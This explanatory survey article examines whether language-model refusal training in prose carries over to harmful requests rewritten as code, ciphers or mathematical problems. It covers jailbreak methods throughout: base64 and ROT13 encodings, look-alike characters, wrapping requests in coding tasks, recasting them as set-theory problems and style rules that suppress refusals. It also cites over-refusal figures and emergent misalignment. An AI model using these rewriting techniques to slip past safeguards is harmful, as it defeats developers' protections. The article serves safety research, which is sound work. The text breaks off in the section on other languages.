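# Whether safety training and red-teaming in ordinary prose protect against harmful requests written as code or mathematics

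## How models are taught to refuse, and how a request can change form

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The companies that build these models train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Most of the training examples, and most of the tests that follow, are in ordinary prose, but people also write to models in programming languages and mathematical notation, which current models handle well. Researchers disagree about whether a model that declines a harmful request in plain English will also decline it when it is rewritten as a programming task or a mathematical problem. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they mean different things by "the same request" and "declines".

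### From raw text to refusal

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed a model huge amounts of varied data over weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Most leading developers keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of its pretraining data. Of 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), 76.1% came from general web pages, 6.89% (409 billion tokens) from code on GitHub, 2.56% from web pages about mathematics and 0.86% from research papers with their notation intact. A shorter round of 100 billion tokens follows, with about 39 billion of them from datasets of code and mathematics. A model trained this way has therefore had a great deal of practice with both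 before the main safety training begins.

Safety fine-tuning is the training after pretraining that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The simplest method is to train the model on example answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which one set of examples pairs harmful requests with refusals and another pairs harmless requests with helpful answers. Training makes the paired answers more probable, and a single number sets how much the harmful set counts relative to the harmless one. Raising that number makes the model safer but may make it less useful.

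Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In direct preference optimization, the version that *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes, each example contains a request, a better answer and a worse one. For safety, the better answer can be a refusal and the worse one a harmful reply, and training moves the model toward the refusal and away from the harmful reply.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from fixed ones. Each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from human judgments, usually through a second model trained to imitate them, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. When a fixed rule can check the answer, such as whether a sum is correct or a program runs, developers call the scores verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a published training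 recipe that uses example answers, preference pairs and verifiable rewards, in that order. The last phase draws its data from two sets of mathematics problems and a set of instructions with checkable constraints. This phase makes the model better at mathematics but does not directly teach it which mathematical requests to refuse.

Not every developer now trains models simply to refuse. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", its newer approach to preventing disallowed content. SC Media reported OpenAI's view that the method produces more helpful answers than refusal-based training and also improves safety. Such an answer may help with the harmless part of a request and leave out the rest, which a simple count of refusals doesn't capture.

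In red-teaming, people deliberately try to draw harmful answers out of a model so that developers can measure the failures that earlier training missed and train against them. Language models can also do this work, and *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) cites 2022 research in which they searched for prompts that would elicit bad outputs. Developers use the findings in what Bengio and colleagues call adversarial training, in which they construct attacks, train the model to handle them properly, and test again. OpenAI describes a loop of this kind in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. The company checked that the new model withstood the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds of automated red-teaming.

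Bengio and colleagues observe that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Attackers keep finding new failures, and a single crowdsourcing effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. If nobody on a red team writes requests as logic problems, its work will produce no training examples in that form.

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) states that safety training mainly concerns natural-language inputs and outputs, as do the red-team prompts used in it. This fairly described the methods published at the time. Whether it describes the leading models of late 2026 is much less certain, because the public knows little about how developers safeguard their most advanced systems. In its overview, OpenAI says only that Astra's training includes new robustness techniques. Those techniques may well cover code and mathematics.

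### What the tests count

A jailbreak usually means any prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a narrower definition that suits this subject better. The attacker takes a request for something the model has learned to avoid and submits a modified version, hoping for an on-topic response to the original. Wei and colleagues classify each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic response, or unclear, which includes cases where the model misunderstood the prompt or went off topic. They did not grade the responses for accuracy or quality because they were studying how to get past refusal.

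Most papers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests whose answers a judge, usually another language model, marks as harmful compliance. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) uses 159 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, two standard collections. Its judge labels an answer "jailbreak" if it contains substantive harmful content that addresses the original intent, and "refusal" if the model declined, deflected or gave a warning. With only these two labels, the judge has to count answers that Wei and colleagues would class as unclear as one or the other.

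A model that refused everything would get the best possible score on this measure, zero, but would be useless. Developers therefore now tend to report over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, alongside harmful responses. Anthropic, for example, reports Claude Opus 5's high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and its low rate of over-refusal in the same sentence.

During training, a model's refusal rate on harmful requests can change separately from its refusal rate on harmless ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model with a published training recipe, on harmful requests and on harmless ones that matched them in theme, all in plain text. After the example-answer phase, the model refused every harmful request and 45% of the harmless ones. By the end of the recipe, it refused 96%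 of the harmful requests and 16% of the harmless ones. Tülu 3's developers included harmless data in the recipe to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and this seems to have worked, with a small drop in refusals of harmful ones.

Some researchers look inside the model as well as at its answers, and three of their terms come up often:

- An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and word position on the way to its output. Two requests that look quite different on the page can produce similar activations, and the reverse also happens.
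- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to read off a property, such as whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the information is present, and leaves open whether the model makes any use of it.
- A direction is a line through the space of possible activations along which some property varies, for example how close the model is to refusing. Researchers can intervene on it, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes methods that add a refusal direction to a model's activations, or remove it, to control how much the model refuses.

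### Harmful code and harmful requests in code

A harmful request written as code, which is the concern here, is different from a request for code. "Write me a program that sorts my recipes" is prose that asks for software, while a request for a soup recipe written as a programming exercise is code that asks for cooking advice. HarmBench includes requests for malware, meaning software that damages or breaks into computers. When such a request is an English sentence, training in prose ought to cover it as well as it covers anything else. Some requests both ask for code and are written as code. When a model fails on one of those, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the form or the request's resemblance to ordinary security work, so a test that mixes the two is difficult to interpret.

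Wei and colleagues sort the ways a request can change form by whether they alter characters, words or the whole prompt. Four kinds of change account for most of the research on code and mathematics. One request can illustrate all four: "Plan a picnic for six people on Saturday, one of them vegetarian, for under forty pounds."

The mildest change scatters plus signs and Greek letters among the words, which makes the sentence look faintly mathematical but leaves it readable. Character substitution goes a little further and replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, or with the bold letters that mathematicians use. Readers hardly notice the difference, but a computer treats these as different characters, and a lookup table can turn them back. The third kind of change puts the request inside a coding task, as material for a program to work on. The task still contains the sentence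 about the picnic, or its words, and a few mechanical steps would recover it.

All three are surface rewriting, because the original wording stays readable or a fixed procedure can recover it. Some change more than others. A coding task also changes what the model appears to be doing, and tests of character substitution usually add instructions that explain the format, which is a further change.

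Deep rewriting, by contrast, restates the picnic request as an abstract problem. A finite collection contains items, each with a price. Each of six agents accepts some of the items, and one agent accepts only items from a smaller collection. The task is to find a selection that costs at most forty in total and includes at least two items acceptable to each agent, or to prove that none exists.

The mathematical version no longer mentions the picnic, the food, the vegetarian or Saturday. A lookup table can't recover them, because someone decided what to keep and how to express it. The result is a valid mathematical problem that a teacher might set for homework. The study of mathematical encoding by Zhang and colleagues compares two kinds of rewriting. Three of its six rewritings apply mathematical formatting by a fixed rule and leave the text visible or easy to rebuild, while the other three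 recast the content as a coherent problem in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics.

### Three senses of "the same request"

A paper may report that a model refused a request in prose but answered "the same request" in another form. "The same request" can mean at least three things: that the original wording can be recovered from the new version, that the person asking has the same aim, or that a good answer to the new version would be as useful as a good answer to the old one.

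When only the surface of a request is rewritten, recovering the original wording usually also recovers the aim, as far as the wording showed it, and the useful answer does not change. But a model may be unable to recover wording that a computer could easily restore. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether four small open models could decode the altered text they were sent. All four could decode look-alike characters 88 to 98% of the time. Three read the mathematical bold alphabet perfectly, and the fourth, Mistral-7B, could not read it at all. None could read base64, a standard encoding that ordinary software decodes instantly.

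After deep rewriting, a request can stay the same in one of the three senses and change in another. The mathematical version has none of the picnic's wording, so it is a different request in the first sense. The aim may be unchanged if the person who wrote the problem still wants lunch in the park, but the text doesn't show that aim. A student with no picnic in mind could copy the identical problem out of a textbook, and the model would receive exactly the same words. The answer may also be less useful. A correct solution might be "items 2, 5 and 9", which tells people what to buy only if they kept a list of which item was which. It also leaves out Saturday, because the problem had no place for a date.

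This makes responses to harmful requests harder to score. Suppose a model receives a deeply rewritten request and solves the abstract problem correctly, but its answer doesn't refer to the real world. Wei and colleagues would probably call the outcome unclear. Neither label of the two-label judge fits well, since the model neither declined nor gave harmful content that addresses the original intent. A full jailbreak requires the third kind of sameness, which means the answer must provide, in usable form, what was originally requested.

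A rewrite in plain prose can also keep a request's topic while changing what the request asks for. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers edited requests for help with research misconduct and gave both versions to eight models. The models still recognized the edited requests as misconduct at least 94% of the time. Yet when the edit turned a request to do something into a question about whether doing it was acceptable, refusals rose from 52% to 88%. A change in refusals after a rewrite is evidence about form only if the rewrite left the rest of the request alone, and this edit replaced a request for help with a request for a judgment.

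### What would count as transfer

Safety training transfers to a new form when the model both refuses harmful content in that form and still answers harmless content in it. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, refused 92% of harmful requests in plain text and 99% in look-alike characters. That looks like excellent transfer on its own, but the model also refused 99% of harmless requests in look-alike characters, compared with 10% in plain text. The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, which Zhang and colleagues call the harm gap, had vanished in look-alike characters, so the model wasn't responding to the harm.

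Transfer in this sense is a matter of degree and is specific to a particular model and a particular form of request. It is also a property of the model, whereas people use a product that may have separate filters on the model's input or output. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita note that OpenAI's service blocks some biology-related prompts before they reach GPT-5. Blocking these prompts may be good for the public, but it doesn't show what the model learned from its training.

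Surface rewriting is fairly easy to test by taking matched harmful and harmless requests, changing both in the same way, and comparing the results. Deep rewriting is harder to test because the harmless requests must be rewritten with the same care, and someone has to check that each harmful request still requires a harmful answer after it becomes a mathematical problem. If the rewriting has removed the harm along with the wording, solving the problem is harmless and refusing would be over-refusal.

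## The case that safety training does not carry over

The best-known argument that refusal will fail in unfamiliar forms comes from Wei and colleagues, who made it in 2023 after testing GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models available. They call the problem mismatched generalization, meaning that a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not reach. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

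1. Pretraining gives a model skill in many forms of input, among them programming languages, mathematical notation and character encodings.
2. The data for safety training cover few of these forms, and most of the data are ordinary prose.
3. The refusals that a model learns depend on features of those data, including their form as well as the harm in them.
4. Some forms therefore exist in which a model can follow a request but has little tendency to refuse it.

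The first premise is hardly in dispute, since Olmo 3 was pretrained on hundreds of billions of tokens of code. The second is plausible but hard to check. The argument depends most on the third, because if safety training in prose taught a model to look for harm in any input, gaps in that training data would matter little.

Wei and colleagues also argued that scale would not solve the problem, because a larger model trained on more data gains new skills that safety training may miss. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in one simple letter-shifting cipher, for example, but they thought GPT-5 might. They called for "safety-capability parity", in which the safeguards are as sophisticated as the model they guard. They acknowledged that they could confirm their explanation only indirectly, by checking whether prompts designed around it worked, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models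 private.

### The other cause: competing objectives

Wei and colleagues name a second cause of failure, competing objectives, which does not depend on unfamiliar input. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose a developer trains a cooking assistant to obey length limits and to list every allergen. If a user asks in ordinary English for a nut cake recipe in ten words, the two requirements conflict, and the assistant may leave out the allergens.

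In one test of this idea, Wei and colleagues added style rules that got in the way of a normal refusal. GPT-4 then gave on-topic answers to 25% of 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' red-teaming. When the researchers reversed the rules, it answered none. The requests were in plain English both times, so unfamiliar form can't explain the difference.

If safety training fails because data is missing, developers can add it. But Wei and colleagues think more data will not fully resolve failures caused by conflicting aims, because the training objective trades safety against staying close to the pretrained model. They suggest that developers may have to bring human values into pretraining.

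A harmful request inside a coding task could succeed because its form is unusual or because the task gives the model something to finish. The highest success rates that Wei and colleagues report for a single type of prompt, up to 94% on GPT-4, came from prompts that combined both causes, so they are poor evidence for either one alone.

Their tests with base64 are more informative. When both the request and the answer were in base64, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%, and 91% of its outcomes were unclear, which the researchers attributed to its inability to understand the input. Mismatched generalization would produce this pattern, since the weaker model was safer only because it couldn't understand the requests.

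Both models mostly refused when the request was in base64 but the answer was not. GPT-4's figure fell to 9%, or three requests, and Claude's to zero. An unfamiliar request therefore does not seem to be enough on its own to switch refusal off. Wei and colleagues suggest that what a model has already written in its answer influences whether it goes on to refuse, so the form of the output matters as well as the form of the input.

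### What the safety data contain

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), the fullest public count of safety data, reviews 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 88 use chat-style prompts such as questions and instructions, 24 use multiple-choice questions, and 9 use an older format in which the model completes a sentence. English is the only language in 113 datasets (78.5%). The review found 112 datasets made only for evaluation and 6 made up of good example conversations for training.

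This is consistent with the second premise but does not prove it. Röttger and colleagues do not report how many datasets contain requests written as code or mathematics, and they deliberately excluded datasets for code-generation models, so the absence of code from their figures does not mean there are no such datasets. They also found 13 datasets since August 2023 that researchers built to get past safety training, often with elaborate prompts, and some of these may use unusual forms.

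A bigger difficulty is that open datasets may be a poor guide to what companies use. All-industry teams published only 30 of the 144 datasets. Röttger and colleagues also looked at 29 releases of leading models, as of July 2024. Thirteen came with no safety results, and 11 of the other 16 relied at least partly on undisclosed test data. Those figures concern testing, but developers mostly don't disclose their training mixtures either.

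Open research up to the end of 2024 therefore supports the second premise well, but the premise is unverified for today's leading commercial models. There is some reason to expect it has become less true. Wei and colleagues sent their preliminary findings to OpenAI and Anthropic before publication, so both companies have had more than three years to add encoded requests, code and mathematics to their safety data.

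### What refusal attaches to

If a developer's safety data are all English prose, the rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English sentences" fit the data equally well. Which rule the model ends up closer to depends on how training generalizes, which is an empirical question.

There is good evidence that the make-up of a dataset can encourage a model to learn the wrong rule. One example comes from guard models, which are separate models that check prompts or answers for harm. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that WildGuardMix, a published training set for these models, contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". A guard model can score well on such data by looking for the wording of a refusal and largely ignoring the rest of the response. Wei and colleagues are concerned with refusing requests, which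 is a different task from checking text for harm, but models learn both through the same kind of training.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) applies a similar idea to the model's own refusals. It treats a prompt x as the sum of two signals, φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x), where φ_sem represents what the person wants and φ_surf represents superficial patterns of wording. The paper uses the formula as a way to think about the problem and does not suggest that a network keeps the two signals apart. Safety datasets often begin each refusal with the same stock sentence. The paper hypothesizes that, after enough repetition, surface wording from harmful prompts can trigger that sentence even in response to a harmless prompt.

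*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* describes an experiment in which researchers took harmful training requests, removed the harmful intent and kept the rest, which they call a refusal trigger. A request for help with faking a restaurant review, for instance, would leave something like "help me write a restaurant review". The researchers then used GPT-4o to reword each trigger in three steps, moving further from the original each time.

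In one test, the researchers took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and trained it on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers. Before this training, it refused fewer than 4% of the triggers and their rewordings. Afterwards it refused 71% of the triggers and 71% of the closest rewordings, then 64% and 45% of rewordings progressively further from the triggers. All of these requests were harmless, so a model that had learned to refuse only harmful requests would have answered them. The researchers also found that, in a Llama 2 model, the activations for harmless requests it refused were closer to those for the triggers than the activations for harmless requests it answered.

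So refusal does become tied to incidental features of the training data, and it weakens as requests move away from those features. This is most of what the third premise requires. However, the rewordings also removed some of the content, and all of them were still in English prose. The experiment does not show how much of the decline came from the change in wording and how much from the change in subject.

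But the same researchers also found a case in which refusal spread far beyond its training data. After they trained the Llama 3 model on refusals together with a general collection of harmless instructions, it refused 96% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems and 99% of a set of database queries, up from almost none of either. Neither set looks much like a request for help with a crime. This refusal was useless as protection because it did not depend on whether a request was harmful. When the researchers replaced the general instructions with harmless examples modeled on the triggers, the refusal rates dropped to 1% and 5%.

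How far refusal spreads beyond the safety data depends partly on the harmless examples in the training mixture, which teach the model when not to refuse. Refusal therefore may not fade steadily as requests become less like the safety data. A developer who adds a lot of harmless code to keep a model useful to programmers may also teach it that requests in code are safe to answer.

The most careful measurement of distance comes from research on a different kind of training. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, often starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects as well, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied which subjects are affected.

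Before the harmful training, the researchers ran 822 prompts from real users through each original model and recorded the activations. They measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts, taking distance as one minus the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction). After the training, GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how harmful or "evil" it was. Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm score averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order. For the models before training, it was only −0.07.

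The effects of training also carried over only partly from one format to another. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote some of the training sets so that the same content appeared either as ordinary advice or as code, then tested the models with questions in ordinary language. Training on the code versions produced less misalignment than training on the advice versions, with an average drop of 52.5%.

This result is encouraging for anyone who accepts the third premise, but the behavior studied was harmful answering, and refusal may spread differently. The correlations are also for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the relationship was strongest, and both choices make the relationship look stronger. The most serious problem is that distance predicted almost nothing when the researchers changed prompts while keeping their meaning, by paraphrasing them or adding random tokens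 (correlations between −0.23 and +0.07). Rewriting a request as code is also an attempt to change its form and keep its meaning, so it is closer to these changes than to the differences of subject for which the distance measure worked.

### Skill without refusal

According to this argument, a model can be able to work in some form of writing yet not refuse harmful requests written in it. This is easier to test if researchers teach the model the form themselves, as Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) did in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They invented a character encoding that followed a fixed rule and that models would not have seen before. At first, Llama-3-8B could do nothing with it. The model scored zero on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning written in the encoding, and gave no harmful answers.

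They then trained the model on encoded text that contained only harmless material. The table shows the model's results after this training, averaged over three runs with 100 questions in each test.

| Test | Plain text | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 42.3% | 41.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 64.3% |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 1.7% | 40.3% |

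The model became about as competent in the encoding as in plain text, but its refusals did not carry over. In one run that the researchers examined more closely, it complied with 41% of the encoded harmful requests, refused 10%, and gave unclear answers to the other 49%. It still refused harmful requests in plain text almost as often as before, so the extra training had not weakened refusal in general.

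This is the best evidence that mismatched generalization is real, but there is an obvious alternative explanation. The model saw many encoded requests during the extra training, and every one got a helpful answer, so it may have learned to always answer requests in this encoding. That would be a different problem from a refusal rule too narrow to cover the new form. The difference matters for real models because their developers may or may not have included refusals among the training examples written in code.

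Li, Sovrano and colleagues also damaged the encoded text to make it progressively harder to read. When they deleted or replaced enough characters, the model's test scores collapsed and the harmful answers almost disappeared, as expected if a model must understand a request to give a harmful answer. When they inserted extra characters instead, the test scores fell to around zero, but the model still gave harmful answers to 36% of requests. A model can therefore give harmful answers without performing well on a benchmark, perhaps because it can pick up the gist of a request from text too garbled for it to answer an exact question correctly.

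The effect also varied a lot among commercial models, which the researchers taught to use the encoding through examples in the prompt. Harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43% for Gemini 3 Flash and from zero to 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with 1% of the encoded requests, and 70% of the time it dropped the encoding and refused in ordinary English. These services had their own safeguards, so the differences may not come from training alone. The study used only character encodings, and the researchers say their conclusions apply mainly to that controlled setting.

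### The first tests with code and mathematics

Ren and colleagues ran the first large test with code in 2024, on models that developers have since replaced. They placed each of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench inside three versions of a coding task, in which the request looked less and less like a sentence. The eight models were GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, two Claude models, two Llama 2 models and CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with further training on code. GPT-4 judged the answers. On a sample of 50 requests, its verdicts agreed with the majority of human raters 95% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

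The average attack success rate rose from 51% to 68% to 78% as the inputs looked less like prose. In a smaller test on 50 requests, GPT-4-1106 and Claude-2 gave no harmful answers to the plain versions. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety training generalizes less well the further an input is from natural language. Their headline figure of over 80% success on every model is less representative than these averages because it uses the highest of the three success rates for each model.

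The averages combine two different patterns. As the requests became less like prose, attack success against GPT-4-1106 rose from 12% to 32% to 81%, and Claude-2 and the other GPT-4 model followed a similar path. It fell from 94% to 92% to 84% for GPT-3.5, and from 89% to 87% to 84% for the older Claude model. These weaker models failed almost completely on the version closest to prose, so the figure had little room to rise. Ren and colleagues say that the smaller models also struggled to understand the least prose-like version and often mistook the first word of the request for the whole task. This misreading, much like GPT-3.5's trouble with base64, made Llama-2-7b look safer on the third version, where attack success fell to 54% from 88% on the second.

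The version of the attack closest to prose succeeded 93% of the time against CodeLlama, compared with 40% against the Llama 2 model of the same size. CodeLlama's extra training had improved its coding, apparently without extending its refusals to match. But additional training can also weaken refusal generally, and Ren and colleagues did not report a plain-text comparison of these two models that would separate the explanations.

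They suggest that the attack worked because training on code gives models a bias toward completing it, which takes priority over safety. To test this, they made the prompts look more like ordinary code by adding something harmless and unrelated. The attack's success rate rose from 32% to 42% on GPT-4-1106 and from 36% to 54% on Claude-2. The same addition to a plain-text request had no effect. Their explanation seems closer to competing objectives than to mismatched generalization, but the result fits either, since the addition also moved the prompts further from prose.

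Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) report in *CodeMimicry* that the technique Ren and colleagues used succeeded only 28% of the time on average against eight newer models, with 6% on GPT-5 chat and 4% on Claude Sonnet 4. The drop alone doesn't show whether developers trained against this particular technique or whether their newer safety training covers code in general.

The first test with mathematics also dates from 2024. Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics*, recast 120 harmful requests as problems in set theory, abstract algebra and symbolic logic, which is deep rewriting. They tested 11 models, but reported 13 because they counted two Gemini models again with Google's adjustable safety filter switched off. A classifier judged the answers and agreed with human raters on 87% of a sample of 100.

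The models gave harmful answers to the modified requests 73.6% of the time on average, against about 1% for the unmodified ones. Rates for individual models ranged from 65.8% to 87.5%. Newer models were not consistently safer. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4, while Anthropic's larger models did better than its smallest. Turning off Google's filter made little difference, raising the rate of harmful answers from 74.2% to 75.0% on one Gemini model and from 65.8% to 73.3% on the other.

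Errors by the judge could not plausibly explain away the gap between 1% and 73.6%. But the mathematical prompts also included instructions about how to answer, which the plain requests did not. Those instructions may account for some of the gap, and that part would again be a matter of competing objectives.

Bethany and colleagues suggested that rewriting a request as mathematics fundamentally changes how a language model represents it, by enough to get it past the safety training. Many readers will find this explanation more convincing than they should. It rests on a comparison of embeddings, lists of numbers meant to represent the meaning of a text. The average cosine similarity between each request and its mathematical version was 0.27, where 1 would mean that the two embeddings pointed in exactly the same direction.

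The embeddings came from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which was not one of the models tested. The figure shows that this model placed the two versions far apart. It does not show the activations inside GPT-4o or Claude, which the researchers could not examine. The tested models evidently recovered much of the original meaning, or they could not have produced harmful answers related to it.

### What should follow if the argument is right

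If mismatched generalization is the main cause, a model should fail more often as the form of a request moves further from its safety data. The results with code fit this prediction on average, but it is hard to decide what counts as further. Ren and colleagues judged distance by how little an input resembled natural language, and Li, Dai and colleagues found that a more precise measure stopped working when the meaning stayed the same. Unless researchers fix a measure in advance, they can too easily call a form distant because models failed on it. Newer tests that compare surface and deep rewriting of the same requests give a better check.

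Safety training should also fail only where a model understands the form. The model's rate of harmful answers should therefore rise as inputs become less familiar, then fall once it can no longer follow them. Llama-2-7b showed this pattern across the three versions of the coding task. In a more capable model, safety training should continue to fail on harder inputs that a weaker model cannot follow, unless the developer has extended the safety data to match. If competing objectives were the cause, failures would occur in plain prose whenever a prompt created the same conflict, and they would have no particular connection to how unusual the form is.

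Adding refusals of harmful requests in code to the safety data should restore refusal in code, provided that the data also include enough harmless code to keep the model from refusing everything. If the third premise is right, the improvement should be mostly limited to code, with less effect on mathematics or on encodings that the new data leave out. A model with a more general grasp of harm should need only a few examples to improve across many forms. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training a model to refuse disguised versions of 100 harmful requests just as it refuses the plain ones. The test used 100 new requests in the same format as the training data, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model would refuse harmful requests in a form it had never seen in safety training.

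## The case that safety training carries over

Safety training in English prose could protect against requests in other forms if a model represents a request's meaning separately from its form. Suppose a developer trains a cooking assistant to warn people about nuts, using only English examples. If an English recipe, a French recipe and an ingredients list in a data file all produce the same internal representation of "contains nuts", training can attach the warning to that representation, and the assistant should then warn people in all three cases.

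Let h(x) be the activations that a request x produces partway through a model, and let g be the rest of the model, which turns those activations into an answer or a refusal. If safety training mainly changes g, and a rewritten request x′ gives h(x′) ≈ h(x), the model should treat the two requests alike. This is a simplification, because training also changes h, but it shows where the disagreement lies. The argument by Wei and colleagues can hold even if a model understands base64 well, as long as refusal depends on some part of h(x) that the rewriting changes.

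A model that reasons before it answers can also connect the two forms by restating the request in plain words and judging the restatement, which is the kind of text its safety training covered. The activations for the original and rewritten requests then don't need to be similar at the start, as long as the model can translate the request and does so before answering.

### Reasoning from a written policy

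OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a training method that relies on this kind of reasoning. The company used it for its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought (their working) before they answer. The method has four steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give the model prompts together with the text of the relevant safety policy, and collect its reasoning and answers. A second model, which also has the policy, scores these, and the developers keep the good ones.
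3. They delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. The reasoning in these examples cites a policy that the prompt no longer contains, so the model has to learn the policy itself.
4. They use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning further, with the second model again supplying scores.

No person has to write the answers or the reasoning. In earlier methods, developers used the policy only to decide which answers were good, and the model had to work out the rule from examples. OpenAI argues that this uses data inefficiently and teaches the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests poorly. The argument also applies to the form of a request, because developers can write in the policy that the rule covers harmful requests in any form, which examples in English prose leave open.

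OpenAI illustrates the method with a request written in ROT13, a letter-shifting cipher, with added instructions meant to encourage compliance. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the text, recognized that the user wanted to hide payments from the police, reviewed the policy and refused. Wei and colleagues had feared that later models would learn to decode such requests without learning to refuse them, but in this example o1 did both.

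o1 also did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting a standard set of jailbreaks while still answering harmless requests that look harmful. OpenAI reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in training. But its announcement doesn't list the forms of request in the training data, so the ROT13 example could show either generalization or practice. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o doesn't help, because the two differ in much more than their safety data. A direct test would train the same model with and without encoded requests in its safety data, then give both versions encoded requests.

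*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to such a test because its training data are known. The researchers had AI agents write reasoning that applied safety policies to requests, then trained two open models, Mixtral and Qwen, on the results. With only 5,000 of these examples, safe responses rose from 76% to 96% on requests similar to the training data and from 31% to 86% on less similar ones. Although the training included no jailbreaks, Mixtral responded safely to 94% of jailbreaks and Qwen to 95%, better than after ordinary safety training. The researchers warn that such training can increase over-refusal and make a model less useful in general.

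This is good evidence that policy reasoning generalizes beyond the training prompts. However, many jailbreaks are elaborate prose, and success against those doesn't establish success against harmful requests written as code or mathematics.

### What remains after the training

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied a less resource-intensive version of OpenAI's method, in which a stronger "teacher" model writes the reasoning and a smaller "student" learns from it. They used seven teachers and six students, and tested the students on three sets of jailbreak or harmful prompts. The students learned to reason in the new style but still gave some unsafe answers, often after reasoning about safety.

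When the researchers drew eight answers to each prompt, many prompts that had first produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. The student's activations for unsafe answers were also closer to its activations before training. Pathmanathan and Huang infer that the old behavior remained after training. Choosing whichever of the eight answers was least like the original model's reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on average across the three tests.

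*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* describes a similar pattern after ordinary refusal training. Sampling more answers and keeping the best made models much safer against unfamiliar attacks, which suggests that they had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it reliably. This is encouraging for the view that safety training carries over, because a model that fails on an unfamiliar form of request may still be able to recognize the harm. The unreliability is also a problem for that view, because an attacker who can try several times needs only one bad answer.

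The students had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and learned their reasoning from other models, so these results may not apply to OpenAI's much larger ones. More generally, Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that harmless training in mathematical or coding reasoning can lead a model to justify answering requests it would otherwise refuse, for example by assuming that the person asking has innocent motives. Reasoning seems to help when developers have trained a model to apply a safety policy, but it can make the model less safe when they have trained it only to solve problems.

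### Refusal in other languages

Translation is a natural test of whether refusal depends on form, because a good translation changes almost every word but keeps the request. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful English prompts into 13 other languages. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of three open models complied with in five of the languages.

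| Model | English | German | Russian | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 9.6% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Refusal held up very well in German and Russian, less well in Korean, and badly in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers but relatively few computational resources.

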